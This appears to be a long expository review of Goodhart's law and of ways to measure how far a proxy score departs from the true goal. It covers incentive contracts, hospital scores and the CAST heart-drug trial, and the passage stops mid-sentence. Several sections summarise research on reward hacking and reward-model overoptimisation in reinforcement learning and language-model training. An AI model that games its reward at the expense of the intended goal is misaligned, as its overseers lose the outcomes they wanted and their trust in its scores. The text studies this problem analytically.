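Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem deals with lower bounds like this. For any level of true value *u*, however low, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value down to *u* or below, provided that a condition called compactness holds and some unmeasured attribute has a low enough lower bound.

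Compactness requires that, for every *u*, the set of states within the budget and worth at least *u* is compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. The test leaves out the lower bounds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain loosely that, under this condition, changing the world too much in any direction gives a result that is either infeasible or undesirable.

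The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy among those worth at least *u*, which exists because a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a compact set. From there, the optimiser can reduce an unmeasured attribute, if its lower bound allows, and use the freed resources to increase a measured one. The proxy is then higher than in any state worth at least *u*, so an optimiser that brings the proxy to its maximum must eventually leave those states permanently.

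The converse also holds. If compactness fails, the optimiser can maximise at least one incomplete proxy while the true value keeps returning to some fixed level.

The happiness and beauty example satisfies compactness. However low *y* falls, *x* can never exceed about 4.32, so eventually each unit taken from *y* lowers the value by almost a full unit. The example with value *x* + 2*y* does not satisfy compactness, because moving a unit of budget from *x* to *y* always adds one to the value, so repeating the move increases the value without limit.

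This suggests that the danger comes from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the value that a little more of it would add, divided by what it would cost:

sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*),

where *U* is true value, *C* is cost and *sᵢ* is the level of the attribute. They prove that compactness holds if three things are true: sensitivity declines towards zero as an attribute grows, value and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the extra cost of an attribute never drops below some fixed positive amount. A proxy then keeps directing resources to attributes that already have plenty.

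The paper illustrates its model with a website that ranks content for its users. The designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these attributes. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The site starts with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely difficult to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

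When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran this example, the true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell below where it had started. The same eventually happened when they used any other pair of attributes as the proxy.

Suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares add up to 100 and the value is 16. As revenue and engagement quality rise and diversity and well-being fall, the value climbs to 20, when all four are at 5. It then drops to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.07 and the other two are at 0.

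The loss stops there, even though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as meeting the conditions of their second theorem. Because the levels are squared, a level of −3 uses as many resources as a level of 3, so pushing diversity below 0 would use resources instead of freeing them. This breaks the model's rule that resource use rises with every attribute. If the attributes cannot go below 0, the rule holds, but the lower bounds limit the damage. The example illustrates well how value can rise and then fall, but it does not show unlimited harm.

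### Neth's objections and his alternative

Neth has two objections to using compactness to explain proxy failure.

Compactness does not guarantee a loss. In the happiness and beauty example, which is compact, someone who starts at (2, 2) and maximises *x* ends up slightly better off because *y* cannot fall below 0. If the lower bound were just under −0.26, the gain would become a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that the bound has to be low enough, so the example does not contradict their theorem. But many real attributes have a natural minimum, which limits what the theorem can explain. For example, if a school drops music to concentrate on tested subjects, the time it spends teaching music cannot fall below zero.

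His other objection is that compactness rules out any true value that has a lowest possible level. Suppose no state can be worth less than 0. Then the set of states worth at least 0 includes every state within the budget, and this set extends downwards forever once the test ignores lower bounds. So compactness fails, however badly the proxy behaves.

Neth shows this by replacing the value *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^−(*x* + *y*)), which is always between 0 and 1. This keeps all states in the same order from worst to best. Maximising *x* from (3, 3) still lowers the value, from about 0.998 to 0.986, but compactness no longer holds. It seems wrong for the explanation of a failure to depend on the scale used to express value.

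He proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one unmeasured attribute is above its lower bound.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmeasured attribute is above its lower bound at the start, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its lower bound is worse than the start.

Since optimisation drives all unmeasured attributes to their lower bounds, Minimal Balance implies that the proxy's final state is not the best one available. Actual Balance implies that the final state is worse than doing nothing. When someone starts at (3, 3), both conditions hold, because the best state with *y* = 0 is worth only 4.25. At (2, 2), only Minimal Balance holds. (Neth also turns these two comparisons, with the best state and with the starting state, into measures of how much a proxy loses.)

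Neither condition depends on the scale, because Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states and Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best. Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing attributes to people bargaining over a fixed sum of money, where a good settlement would not leave everyone who was absent with nothing. For Actual Balance, his example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might do well to accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them, but no number of completely insignificant papers would make up for the lost significance.

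### How much does Actual Balance assume?

The Actual Balance assumption is close to what Neth wants to prove, which is that the proxy's final state is worse than the start. Under this assumption, *every* feasible state with a certain attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. The theorem adds only that the optimiser will end in one of these states whatever route it takes, so the claim that this is harmful comes entirely from the assumption.

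The argument is still useful because it identifies the question that people need to settle in each case. The published hospital score omits two attributes, waiting time and dignity. Actual Balance is easy to accept for waiting time, since a hospital where patients wait forever treats nobody. It is harder to accept for dignity. Some patients would put up with very rude staff for a much better chance of survival, and for them the condition might be false.

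The condition is also more plausible when the starting point is fairly good. Neth accepts it on the grounds that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that things are often the way they are for some reason. This argument is much less convincing for a failing hospital, which is closer to (2, 2) than to (3, 3).

Given the rest of the model, Actual Balance is enough for harm, but proxy failure can also happen without it. Suppose a building has two fire exits, and its owner maximises the floor space available to rent. Closing either exit alone might be worth the extra space, so Actual Balance fails for each exit. But the proxy doesn't depend on either exit, so the owner closes both.

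### Moderate pressure

These results all describe where optimisation ends if it continues for long enough, but not how quickly it gets there. Neth accepts this limitation.

In the table above, moderate pressure does no harm. The true value is still 6 when *x* reaches 4, about four fifths of the way from its starting level to its maximum, and stopping at 3.58 would have raised it. Nearly all the damage comes from the last fifth of the proxy's improvement.

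But the table assumes that the optimiser lowers *y* only when raising *x* requires it, and the model does not include that restriction. An optimiser could immediately cut *y* from 3 to 0 and raise *x* only from 3 to 3.1. The proxy would improve slightly while the true value fell by almost half. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser may waste resources like this, the only way to be sure of avoiding a loss is to switch it off at once.

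They get a better result for an efficient optimiser, which gives up an unmeasured attribute only in order to raise a measured one. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity and weighs them as the true value does, then small enough improvements in the proxy also improve the true value. In the happiness and beauty example, once the budget is fully used, raising *x* helps for as long as *x* is below *y*. (This result is also the basis for their proposal to keep changing the proxy.)

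A quite different model also suggests that limited pressure can help. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a designer who can give an agent only limited information about which outcomes are good. The true value of an outcome is always between −1 and 1, so their argument does not depend on outcomes being infinitely bad. They compare a very capable agent that maximises the proxy with one that acts without any information.

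The uninformed agent achieves nothing useful but does little harm. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a robot with random controls, which would just fall over. The capable agent can bring about extreme outcomes, few of which are good, so its proxy has to identify many good ones in case any particular one is unattainable. Under their assumptions, this takes so much information that in practice the capable agent does worse than the uninformed one.

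They then add a penalty for behaving differently from the uninformed agent. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure beats the uninformed agent, as long as some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". It proves that a suitable combination exists, but not that a given proxy is suitable or when to stop optimising. Their proof that strong pressure is harmful also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others, or at least about those outside its own group, but real preferences are more regular.

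So the theory supports stopping the pursuit of an incomplete score at some point, not a general rule against pursuing one. But when to stop depends on the true value, which people often cannot measure.

### Noise and the starting point

John Wentworth argues in *Constructing Goodhart*, a blog post about building a simple mathematical model of Goodhart's law, that some inaccurate proxies don't become harmful however hard people push them. If a proxy is the objective plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, choosing the highest proxy value is still the best policy on average.

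The calculation is simple when both parts follow a normal distribution. Let the proxy be *M* = *G* + *N*, where the goal *G* and the noise *N* are independent and both average 0. Then

expected *G*, given *M* = *m* × variance of *G* / (variance of *G* + variance of *N*).

If the variances are equal, an option that scores 2 has an expected goal value of 1, and an option that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2. The higher-scoring option falls further short of its score on average, but it is still the better option.

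So noise alone does not cause the harm, and Wentworth looks for an explanation in how causes are connected. His example is the story of Soviet authorities judging factories by the number of nails they made. The economic value of the nails depends on their number, size and strength. If a factory uses the count only to decide how many machines to run, the count is a good proxy, because the number of machines affects nothing else that matters. But the shape of the mould affects both number and size, so a factory that chooses its mould by the count will make huge numbers of tiny, useless nails.

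Even this does not guarantee harm. A factory that starts with a random mould is as likely to have one that is too large as one that is too small. If its nails are so large that they are useless, switching to a smaller mould can give it both more nails and nails of a more useful size.

Wentworth argues that real organisations rarely start like this, because people have usually made the easy improvements already. They are therefore close to a *Pareto-optimal* state, where nobody can improve one attribute without making another worse. From there, the factory can only make more nails by sacrificing size or strength. The overall value may still rise for a while, for example if the factory has been too perfectionist, but continued pressure to make more nails will eventually cause it to fall.

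This explains the table's first two rows, since there was unused budget at (3, 3) and none at (3.58, 3). It may also explain why people adopt bad proxies. A commenter on Wentworth's post proposed a model much like Neth's, and someone in the discussion noted that *x* goes up with the objective everywhere except on the boundary. People who test a proxy while there is still slack will find that it works well.

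Wentworth's claim about starting points is an informal argument from business experience, and it probably fits some organisations better than others. A well-managed hospital may have already made every improvement that makes nothing else worse, while a badly managed one may have many left to make, so pressure on a narrow score there could improve attributes that the score does not include.

### Heavy-tailed error

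Wentworth's point about noise doesn't hold when extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal. A distribution has *light tails* if extreme values become rare very quickly, as in the normal distribution, and *heavy tails* if they become rare slowly.

Suppose the goal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the chance of an error above *n* falls as 1/*n*³. Someone searches until they find an option with a proxy value of 20. If the goal and the error contributed equally, the goal would have to be 10 standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 10²³ cases. An error of 20 happens about once in 8,000. So the proxy value is almost certainly all error, and the expected goal value is close to average. Searching harder raises the proxy but no longer improves the goal.

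*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proved that the effect of maximising a measure depends on the tails of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. The paper distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart's law, where too much optimisation is useless, from a *strong* one, where it is harmful.

Earlier results of this type assumed that the goal and the discrepancy were independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped this assumption. They found that when the goal and the discrepancy both have light tails, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect. They also constructed an example of overoptimisation with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed discrepancy.

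The same question arises when developers train language models. They often train a model to earn high rewards from a second model, which has learned from human judgements, while penalising the first for departing too far from its original behaviour. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that if the reward has light-tailed error, loosening this penalty allows the best policies to reach arbitrarily high true value. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the original model. The researchers found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed error, but warned that future sources of reward may not be.

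Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that the discrepancy between a proxy and the true goal can grow along any of the many attributes the proxy omits, which makes heavy tails and harm a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They add that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal.

The argument about the breaking point is convincing, but the link from omitted attributes to heavy tails is weaker. An attribute with a limited range, such as dignity rated from 0 to 10, cannot contribute a heavy tail. Even an omitted attribute with heavy tails does no harm if it varies independently of the score. If a ministry selects the hospitals with the highest survival rates, and dignity is unrelated to survival, dignity in those hospitals will be average. Omission causes damage only if high scores go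 with low levels of the unmeasured attribute, as they do when both draw on the same budget.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these mechanisms into four variants, which often occur together. A dimension gap can contribute to all four, but not always in the same way.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Hospital example | Can a dimension gap produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
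| Regressional | Choosing a high score also selects for whatever separates the score from the goal | The highest scorers have only average dignity | Yes |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds at ordinary scores fails at extreme ones | Survival and dignity rise together until the budget runs out | Yes, when attributes compete |
| Causal | Someone raises the score by a route that does not improve the goal | A manager alters the death records | Sometimes, but falsification needs no gap |
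| Adversarial | People with aims of their own exploit the score | Surgeons turn away the sickest patients | It can provide the opportunity, but not the motive |

*Regressional* failure is the mildest of the four variants that Garrabrant first described in his blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The post advises people who face only this problem to choose the option with the highest proxy value anyway.

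*Extremal* failure is closest to what happens in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. In Garrabrant's example, a goal and a proxy are positively correlated, and only points inside a large circle around their average are possible. Someone draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy. When the number of draws is modest, drawing more improves both quantities. When it is enormous, the point kept is close to the spot on the circle's edge where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is only average. The limit on what is possible then determines the result, and the correlation no longer matters.

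Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failure into two types. In the first, people used a formula that was too simple and held only over the range they had observed. Omitting an attribute can cause this if the attribute hardly varied in the past but starts to vary under optimisation pressure. In the second, the relationship itself changes beyond some point. This type doesn't require a dimension gap, because it can arise from a fault in measuring a single attribute. For example, an instrument may give readings that are too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for.

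*Causal* failure occurs when someone intervenes. Manheim and Garrabrant's examples include a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, which weakens the relationship between their scores on two tests, and another who changes the grades. A score that covered every attribute would be just as vulnerable to changed grades. The nail factory's small mould is also an intervention, but it does harm only because the count leaves out size.

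Garrabrant's test for causal failure is whether it disappears when people choose among existing cases without changing them. A ministry that sends patients to hospitals with low staff turnover may get them better care, but if it pays nurses bonuses to stay, turnover may fall without any improvement in care.

*Adversarial* failure involves someone else's goals. In one version, a person who knows which score an authority will use makes choices that turn the authority's selection to their own advantage. In another, the authority creates the problem by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India that may not be true. The British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the person seeking the reward finds and changes a cause of the score that the authority did not observe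 or assumed was constant. In the cobra story, that cause was the supply of snakes, which a count of dead ones does not record.

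## How can the misalignment of a measure be expressed as a number?

Economists took up this question early because firms have to decide how strongly to tie pay to a measure that covers only part of a job. They asked how large a bonus based on such a measure should be, and later what share of the possible benefit it can deliver. Computer scientists have since used similar geometry to compare the goals they give to learning programs.

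### The best bonus for a partial measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test.

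In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into teaching basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The teacher does some of both even without a bonus, but more work on one makes extra work on the other more burdensome.

If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is

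α = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of basic and higher-order teaching. *C*₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the burden of adding effort to the other, and *C*₂₂ measures how quickly higher-order teaching becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of higher-order teaching that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of basic teaching. The formula therefore subtracts the value of the higher-order teaching that the bonus displaces from the value of the basic teaching it encourages.

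Suppose a unit of basic teaching is worth 1 and displaces half a unit of higher-order teaching.

| Value of a unit of higher-order teaching | Value displaced | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

A negative bonus would reward teachers for low scores, which they could easily produce on purpose. In practice, then, the best bonus in the last row is zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. If the teacher dislikes risk and the test is noisy, the best bonus moves closer to zero in the other rows too. But if the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger than *B*₁.

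Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more extreme example, in which a homeowner hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. The builder is happy to work up to a certain number of hours and doesn't care how those hours are divided, so a homeowner who pays a fixed wage can ask for a sensible mix. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, gives the builder a reason to put every hour into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless, so the best contract has no bonus.

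That result depends on the builder finding an hour of one task exactly as tiring as an hour of the other. If the builder even slightly preferred variety, a tiny bonus would shift only a little effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example to explain why home renovation contracts so rarely reward punctuality, though they also mention that homeowners often change the design, which would nullify a punctuality clause. Field tests are needed to find out how real workers respond.

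### Baker's angle

The best bonus shows how strongly to use a measure, but not how much a better measure would be worth. The economist George Baker studied imperfect measures of a worker's contribution in 1992. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), he described performance measures by their distortion and risk, and expressed distortion as an angle.

Suppose a hospital chooses a list of efforts, *a*, with one entry each for survival, infection control, waiting time and dignity. The list *f* gives the value to patients of one unit of each effort, and *g* gives that unit's effect on the published score. The total value is *f*·*a*, the sum of the products of matching entries, and the score is *g*·*a*. Effort costs the hospital ½|*a*|², half the sum of the squared efforts. The ministry pays a fixed sum plus *b* for each point of the score, and the hospital doesn't mind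 risk.

- The hospital maximises *b*(*g*·*a*) − ½|*a*|², so it chooses *a* = *bg*.
- The surplus, which is value minus the cost of effort, is then *b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²|*g*|².
- This is largest when *b* = *f*·*g* / |*g*|².
- At that rate the surplus is (*f*·*g*)² / (2|*g*|²). Since *f*·*g* = |*f*||*g*| cos θ, where θ is the angle between *f* and *g*, this equals ½|*f*|² cos²θ.
- If the ministry could dictate every effort, it would choose *a* = *f*, for a surplus of ½|*f*|².

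**The measure can therefore deliver a share cos²θ of the attainable surplus.** If all four attributes matter equally, *f* = (1, 1, 1, 1). A score that counts only survival and infection control has *g* = (1, 1, 0, 0). Then *f*·*g* = 2, |*f*| = 2 and |*g*| ≈ 1.41, so cos θ ≈ 0.71 and cos²θ = 0.5. The best bonus rate is 1, which yields a surplus of 1 instead of the attainable 2.

More generally, a score that gives equal weight to *k* of *n* equally important attributes can deliver *k*/*n* of the surplus. If the omitted attributes, waiting time and dignity, matter only half as much as the other two, the share rises from 50% to 80%. The angle also reflects incorrect weights. If only survival and infection control matter, and survival matters three times as much, then *f* = (3, 1). A score that weights them equally has *g* = (1, 1) and also delivers 80%.

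Baker's other property, risk, enters when the hospital dislikes an uncertain income. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, give the best bonus for this case as *f*·*g* / (|*g*|² + *r*σ²), where *r* is the hospital's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise in the score. The share of the surplus becomes

cos²θ × |*g*|² / (|*g*|² + *r*σ²).

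The first factor reflects the dimension gap, and the second reflects error. More data can bring the second factor close to 1 but cannot change the first.

In Baker's model, the bonus for survival doesn't make waiting time or dignity worse. The hospital puts no effort into either, but it would have put in none without the bonus. A share of 50% therefore means that half the possible benefit is missing, not that patients are worse off than before. The model differs from Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher example mainly in the cost of effort. Baker's cost is a sum of separate squares, so work on survival doesn't make work on dignity harder. If nurses were already kind without being paid for it, the bonus wouldn't change that. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the tasks compete, so the bonus reduces unpaid work that people were already doing.

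### Criticism of the angle

Baker's angle compares what patients value with what the score counts, but it ignores how hard each task is. Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, allows tasks to differ in difficulty, so that effort *aᵢ* costs ½ψᵢ*aᵢ*². With no aversion to risk, the share of the surplus that the measure can deliver becomes

(Σ *fᵢgᵢ*/ψᵢ)² / (Σ *fᵢ*²/ψᵢ × Σ *gᵢ*²/ψᵢ).

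This is still a squared cosine, but only after dividing each entry of *f* and *g* by the square root of ψᵢ. In the table, every attribute matters equally, and ψ is 1 for survival and infection control.

| ψ for waiting time and dignity | Baker's angle | Share from scoring survival and infection control | Share from scoring waiting time and dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (harder) | 45° | 80% | 20% |
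| 1 (the same) | 45° | 50% | 50% |
| ¼ (easier) | 45° | 20% | 80% |

The angle is 45° throughout, but the loss ranges from 20% to 80%. A ministry that can afford only one of the two scores should choose differently for different hospitals. Thiele similarly concludes that the ranking of measures can depend on the abilities of the people they apply to.

Kaarbøe and Olsen also note that a bonus is seldom the only reward. Even without one, teachers may teach to the test because good results make them look talented and lead to higher pay later. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's basic model, a better-aligned measure still gives a larger surplus. But when employers can also observe something they cannot write into a contract, such as signs of quality, a distorted measure can be better.

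In a simplified example, quantity and quality are equally valuable, so *f* = (1, 1), and workers already put one unit of effort into quality to impress future employers. A bonus for quantity alone can bring their effort to the ideal (1, 1), even though the angle between *f* and this measure is 45°. A perfectly aligned measure, *g* = (1, 1), also rewards quality, which workers already have a reason to pursue. The best effort it can produce is (0.5, 1.5), which gives only 75% of the possible surplus.

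The angle is therefore most useful when the tasks are about equally difficult and nothing else pushes people towards one of them. Using it also means assuming that a unit of effort on survival is always worth the same, however high survival already is. The damage in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model came largely from giving more and more to attributes that already had plenty, which a single fixed angle cannot describe.

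### Why almost any two goals can conflict

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it numerical rewards for its actions. A *policy* is the program's rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. We can calculate a policy's value by counting how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later actions less weight, then multiplying each count by its reward and adding the results. This is a weighted sum, like *f*·*a*. Each reward function is therefore a list of numbers, so we can measure the angle between two of them.

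In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that when every policy is available, including randomized ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

A short calculation shows why. If *f* is the true reward and *g* is the proxy, take a small step in the direction

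*d* = *g*/|*g*| − *f*/|*f*|.

This raises the proxy by |*g*|(1 − cos θ) and lowers the true reward by |*f*|(1 − cos θ). Both amounts are nonzero whenever the angle is above zero. For *f* = (1, 1, 1, 1) and *g* = (1, 1, 0, 0), a full step would raise the proxy by 0.41 and lower the true reward by 0.59. A policy that gives every action some probability can be moved a small step in any direction that the environment permits, so the proxy and the true reward can conflict even when the angle is very small.

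Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cleaning robot. Three rooms are equally worth cleaning, but the owner rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, this proxy never prefers a worse plan to a better one. Allowing chance changes that:

| Plan | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic and the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the attic, and the bedroom half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |

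A proxy can be safe in this sense if the program is limited to a finite list of policies. For any such list, at least one proxy is safe without ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. Limiting the program to policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or that involve very little randomness, does not make the proxy safe.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a pair of policies even if no training process would move from one to the other. For example, a program learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue that discovery. Their theorem shows that conflict is possible for nearly every proxy, so a yes-or-no test is a poor way to compare proxies.

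### How often the true reward fell

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use an angle to measure the degree of misalignment between two reward functions. They first remove differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, such as the same amount added to every reward, and then measure the angle between what remains. This *projected angle* is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies identically.

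They tested it in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. For each world, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to create proxies at various angles to the true reward. They then trained policies on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure and recorded the true reward.

In experiments that produced 30,400 data points, the true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of cases. The researchers generated the rewards at random, so this figure is not an estimate for real systems. A fall of any size counted, even if the policy still ended up better than it started.

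Falls in the true reward were less common at small angles. The researchers explain this geometrically. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides. Inside the shape, training can move straight towards a higher proxy reward, which also raises the true reward if the angle is below 90°. When training reaches a side, it has to move along it, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose the true value is *x* + *y* and the proxy is *x*, so the angle between them is 45°. If gaining one unit of *x* means giving up half a unit of *y*, the true value rises by half a unit. If it means giving up two units of *y*, the true value falls by one. The angle is the same in both cases, so we cannot determine the size of the loss from it unless we also know what trade-offs are possible.

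### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

The angle gives equal weight to everyday changes and changes nobody has ever seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from a reference policy, such as the way people currently do a task, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition because it compares only two policies, one of which is what people would otherwise do.

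Correlation is also the cosine of an angle, but its value depends on which cases occur. The hospital score is again an example, with all four attributes equally important and equally variable.

| How the four ratings vary across hospitals | Correlation between the score and the true value |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.71 |
| With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 0.91 |
| In perfect step | 1 |

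In the first row the correlation equals Baker's cos θ. In the last row it is perfect, although the score still ignores waiting time and dignity. Correlation describes how well a score works for hospitals as they are now, while the angle better indicates what could happen if they began to trade one attribute for another.

### Measuring the loss directly

Neth suggests measuring the damage itself. Let *u* be the true value, *s*₀ the starting state and *s*\* the state that maximises the proxy.

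- **Ideal proxy loss** is the highest feasible value of *u* minus *u*(*s*\*). It compares the result with the best that anyone could have achieved.
- **Actual proxy loss** is *u*(*s*₀) − *u*(*s*\*). It compares the result with leaving things alone.

In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the ideal loss is about 2.40 from any starting state, while the actual loss is positive from (3, 3) and slightly negative from (2, 2). The ideal loss is never smaller than the actual loss, because the best feasible state is at least as good as the starting state.

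The ideal loss is the highest cost at which Neth's comparison favours finding and maximising the true value over maximising the proxy. If the actual loss is positive, it would be better not to pursue the proxy at all. Laidlaw and colleagues' test for hacking amounts to checking whether the actual loss is positive when the reference policy is the starting point. Baker's hospital has an ideal loss of 1, because the bonus achieves a surplus of 1 out of a possible 2, and an actual loss of −1, because there would be no surplus without the bonus.

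If several states maximise the proxy equally well, *s*\* is not unique and the losses depend on which state the optimiser reaches. Neth suggests using the worst of these states.

### Estimating the number from an audit

All these numbers require some knowledge of the objective. Baker's angle requires the value of each attribute, correlation requires the true value of a sample of cases, and Neth's losses require the true value of at least two states. People who lack this information may still be able to get it for a few cases. Karwowski and colleagues point out that developers can estimate the angle directly if they can evaluate the true reward, even by an expensive method such as expert judgement. A ministry could choose 100 hospitals at random and send a panel to each for a week to judge its overall quality of care. If the panels' judgements had a correlation of 0.9 with the published score,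 the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.85 to 0.93. By comparing the judgements with detailed ratings of each attribute, the ministry could also estimate how much each attribute matters and use those estimates to calculate Baker's angle.

This estimate is least reliable where attributes have always moved together. If each hospital's four ratings are equal, the audit will show a perfect correlation, but it cannot separate the value of dignity from the value of survival. If the ministry then tied funding to the score and hospitals raised survival in ways that reduced dignity, a second audit would reveal this only after patients had been affected.

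Audits also miss rare problems. If a serious failure affects 1 patient in 1,000, a random sample of 100 patients has about a 90% chance of including none of those affected. If the panel itself forgets about dignity, the audit measures only how well two incomplete judgements agree.

An estimate that is too optimistic can also undermine safeguards that depend on it. Karwowski and colleagues use an upper limit on the angle to decide when to stop training, and prove that the true reward will not fall if the limit is correct. If the real angle is larger than the limit, the true reward can fall as far as it would without the safeguard.

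## What happened when the missing outcome was measured as well?

Researchers have sometimes recorded both a score that people were trying to improve and an outcome closer to the objective. The results varied across four well-documented cases: heart patients died, Kentucky's pupils learned less than their state test results suggested, Chinese factory workers made more mistakes, and Indian pupils improved even in subjects that earned their teachers nothing.

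### Irregular heartbeats and survival

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Patients with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so drugs that suppress them seemed likely to save lives. A portable recorder can show within a day or so whether a drug suppresses the extra beats, but finding out whether it saves lives takes many more patients and much more time.

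In medicine, a *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that stands in for what matters to patients. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming define what matters as how a patient feels, functions or survives. They explain that trials of such outcomes need substantial resources, so researchers have a strong reason to look for something quicker.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) measured survival as well as the surrogate, suppression of extra heartbeats. The investigators first tested whether one of three drugs, encainide, flecainide or moricizine, suppressed a patient's extra beats. By March 1989 they had found an effective drug for each of 1,727 patients out of 2,309 (75%). Only these patients entered the main trial, where the investigators randomly gave them either the drug that had worked or a placebo. Every patient who received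 a drug in the main trial was therefore taking one that had already suppressed their extra beats.

The investigators stopped using encainide and flecainide early because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* gives the totals for these two drugs after an average of 10 months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
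| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs had appeared to fix.

Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), explain how a treatment can improve a surrogate without helping the patient. They describe four possibilities:

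- The surrogate is not one of the causes of the harm, so changing it makes no difference.
- The disease does harm in several ways, and the treatment blocks only the one that involves the surrogate.
- The treatment works in a way that the surrogate does not reflect.
- The treatment has effects of its own that have nothing to do with the disease.

The first two can make a drug useless or disappointing, but they can't make it kill people. The CAST drugs must have done something else that didn't show up in the count of extra beats.

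We can write a drug's effect on deaths as the effect of suppressing the extra beats plus the effect of everything else it does. In CAST the sum was 4.8 extra deaths per 100 patients. The drugs' other effects caused 4.8 deaths per 100 if suppression prevented none, or 5.8 if it prevented one. We can't tell from CAST how many deaths suppression prevented, if any, so the trial doesn't show that the extra beats are harmless.

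A reliable surrogate has to meet a demanding condition. DeMets, in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, requires it to predict the outcome and also to capture all of the treatment's effects on that outcome. If *S* is the surrogate, *T* the outcome and *Z* the treatment, the second requirement is

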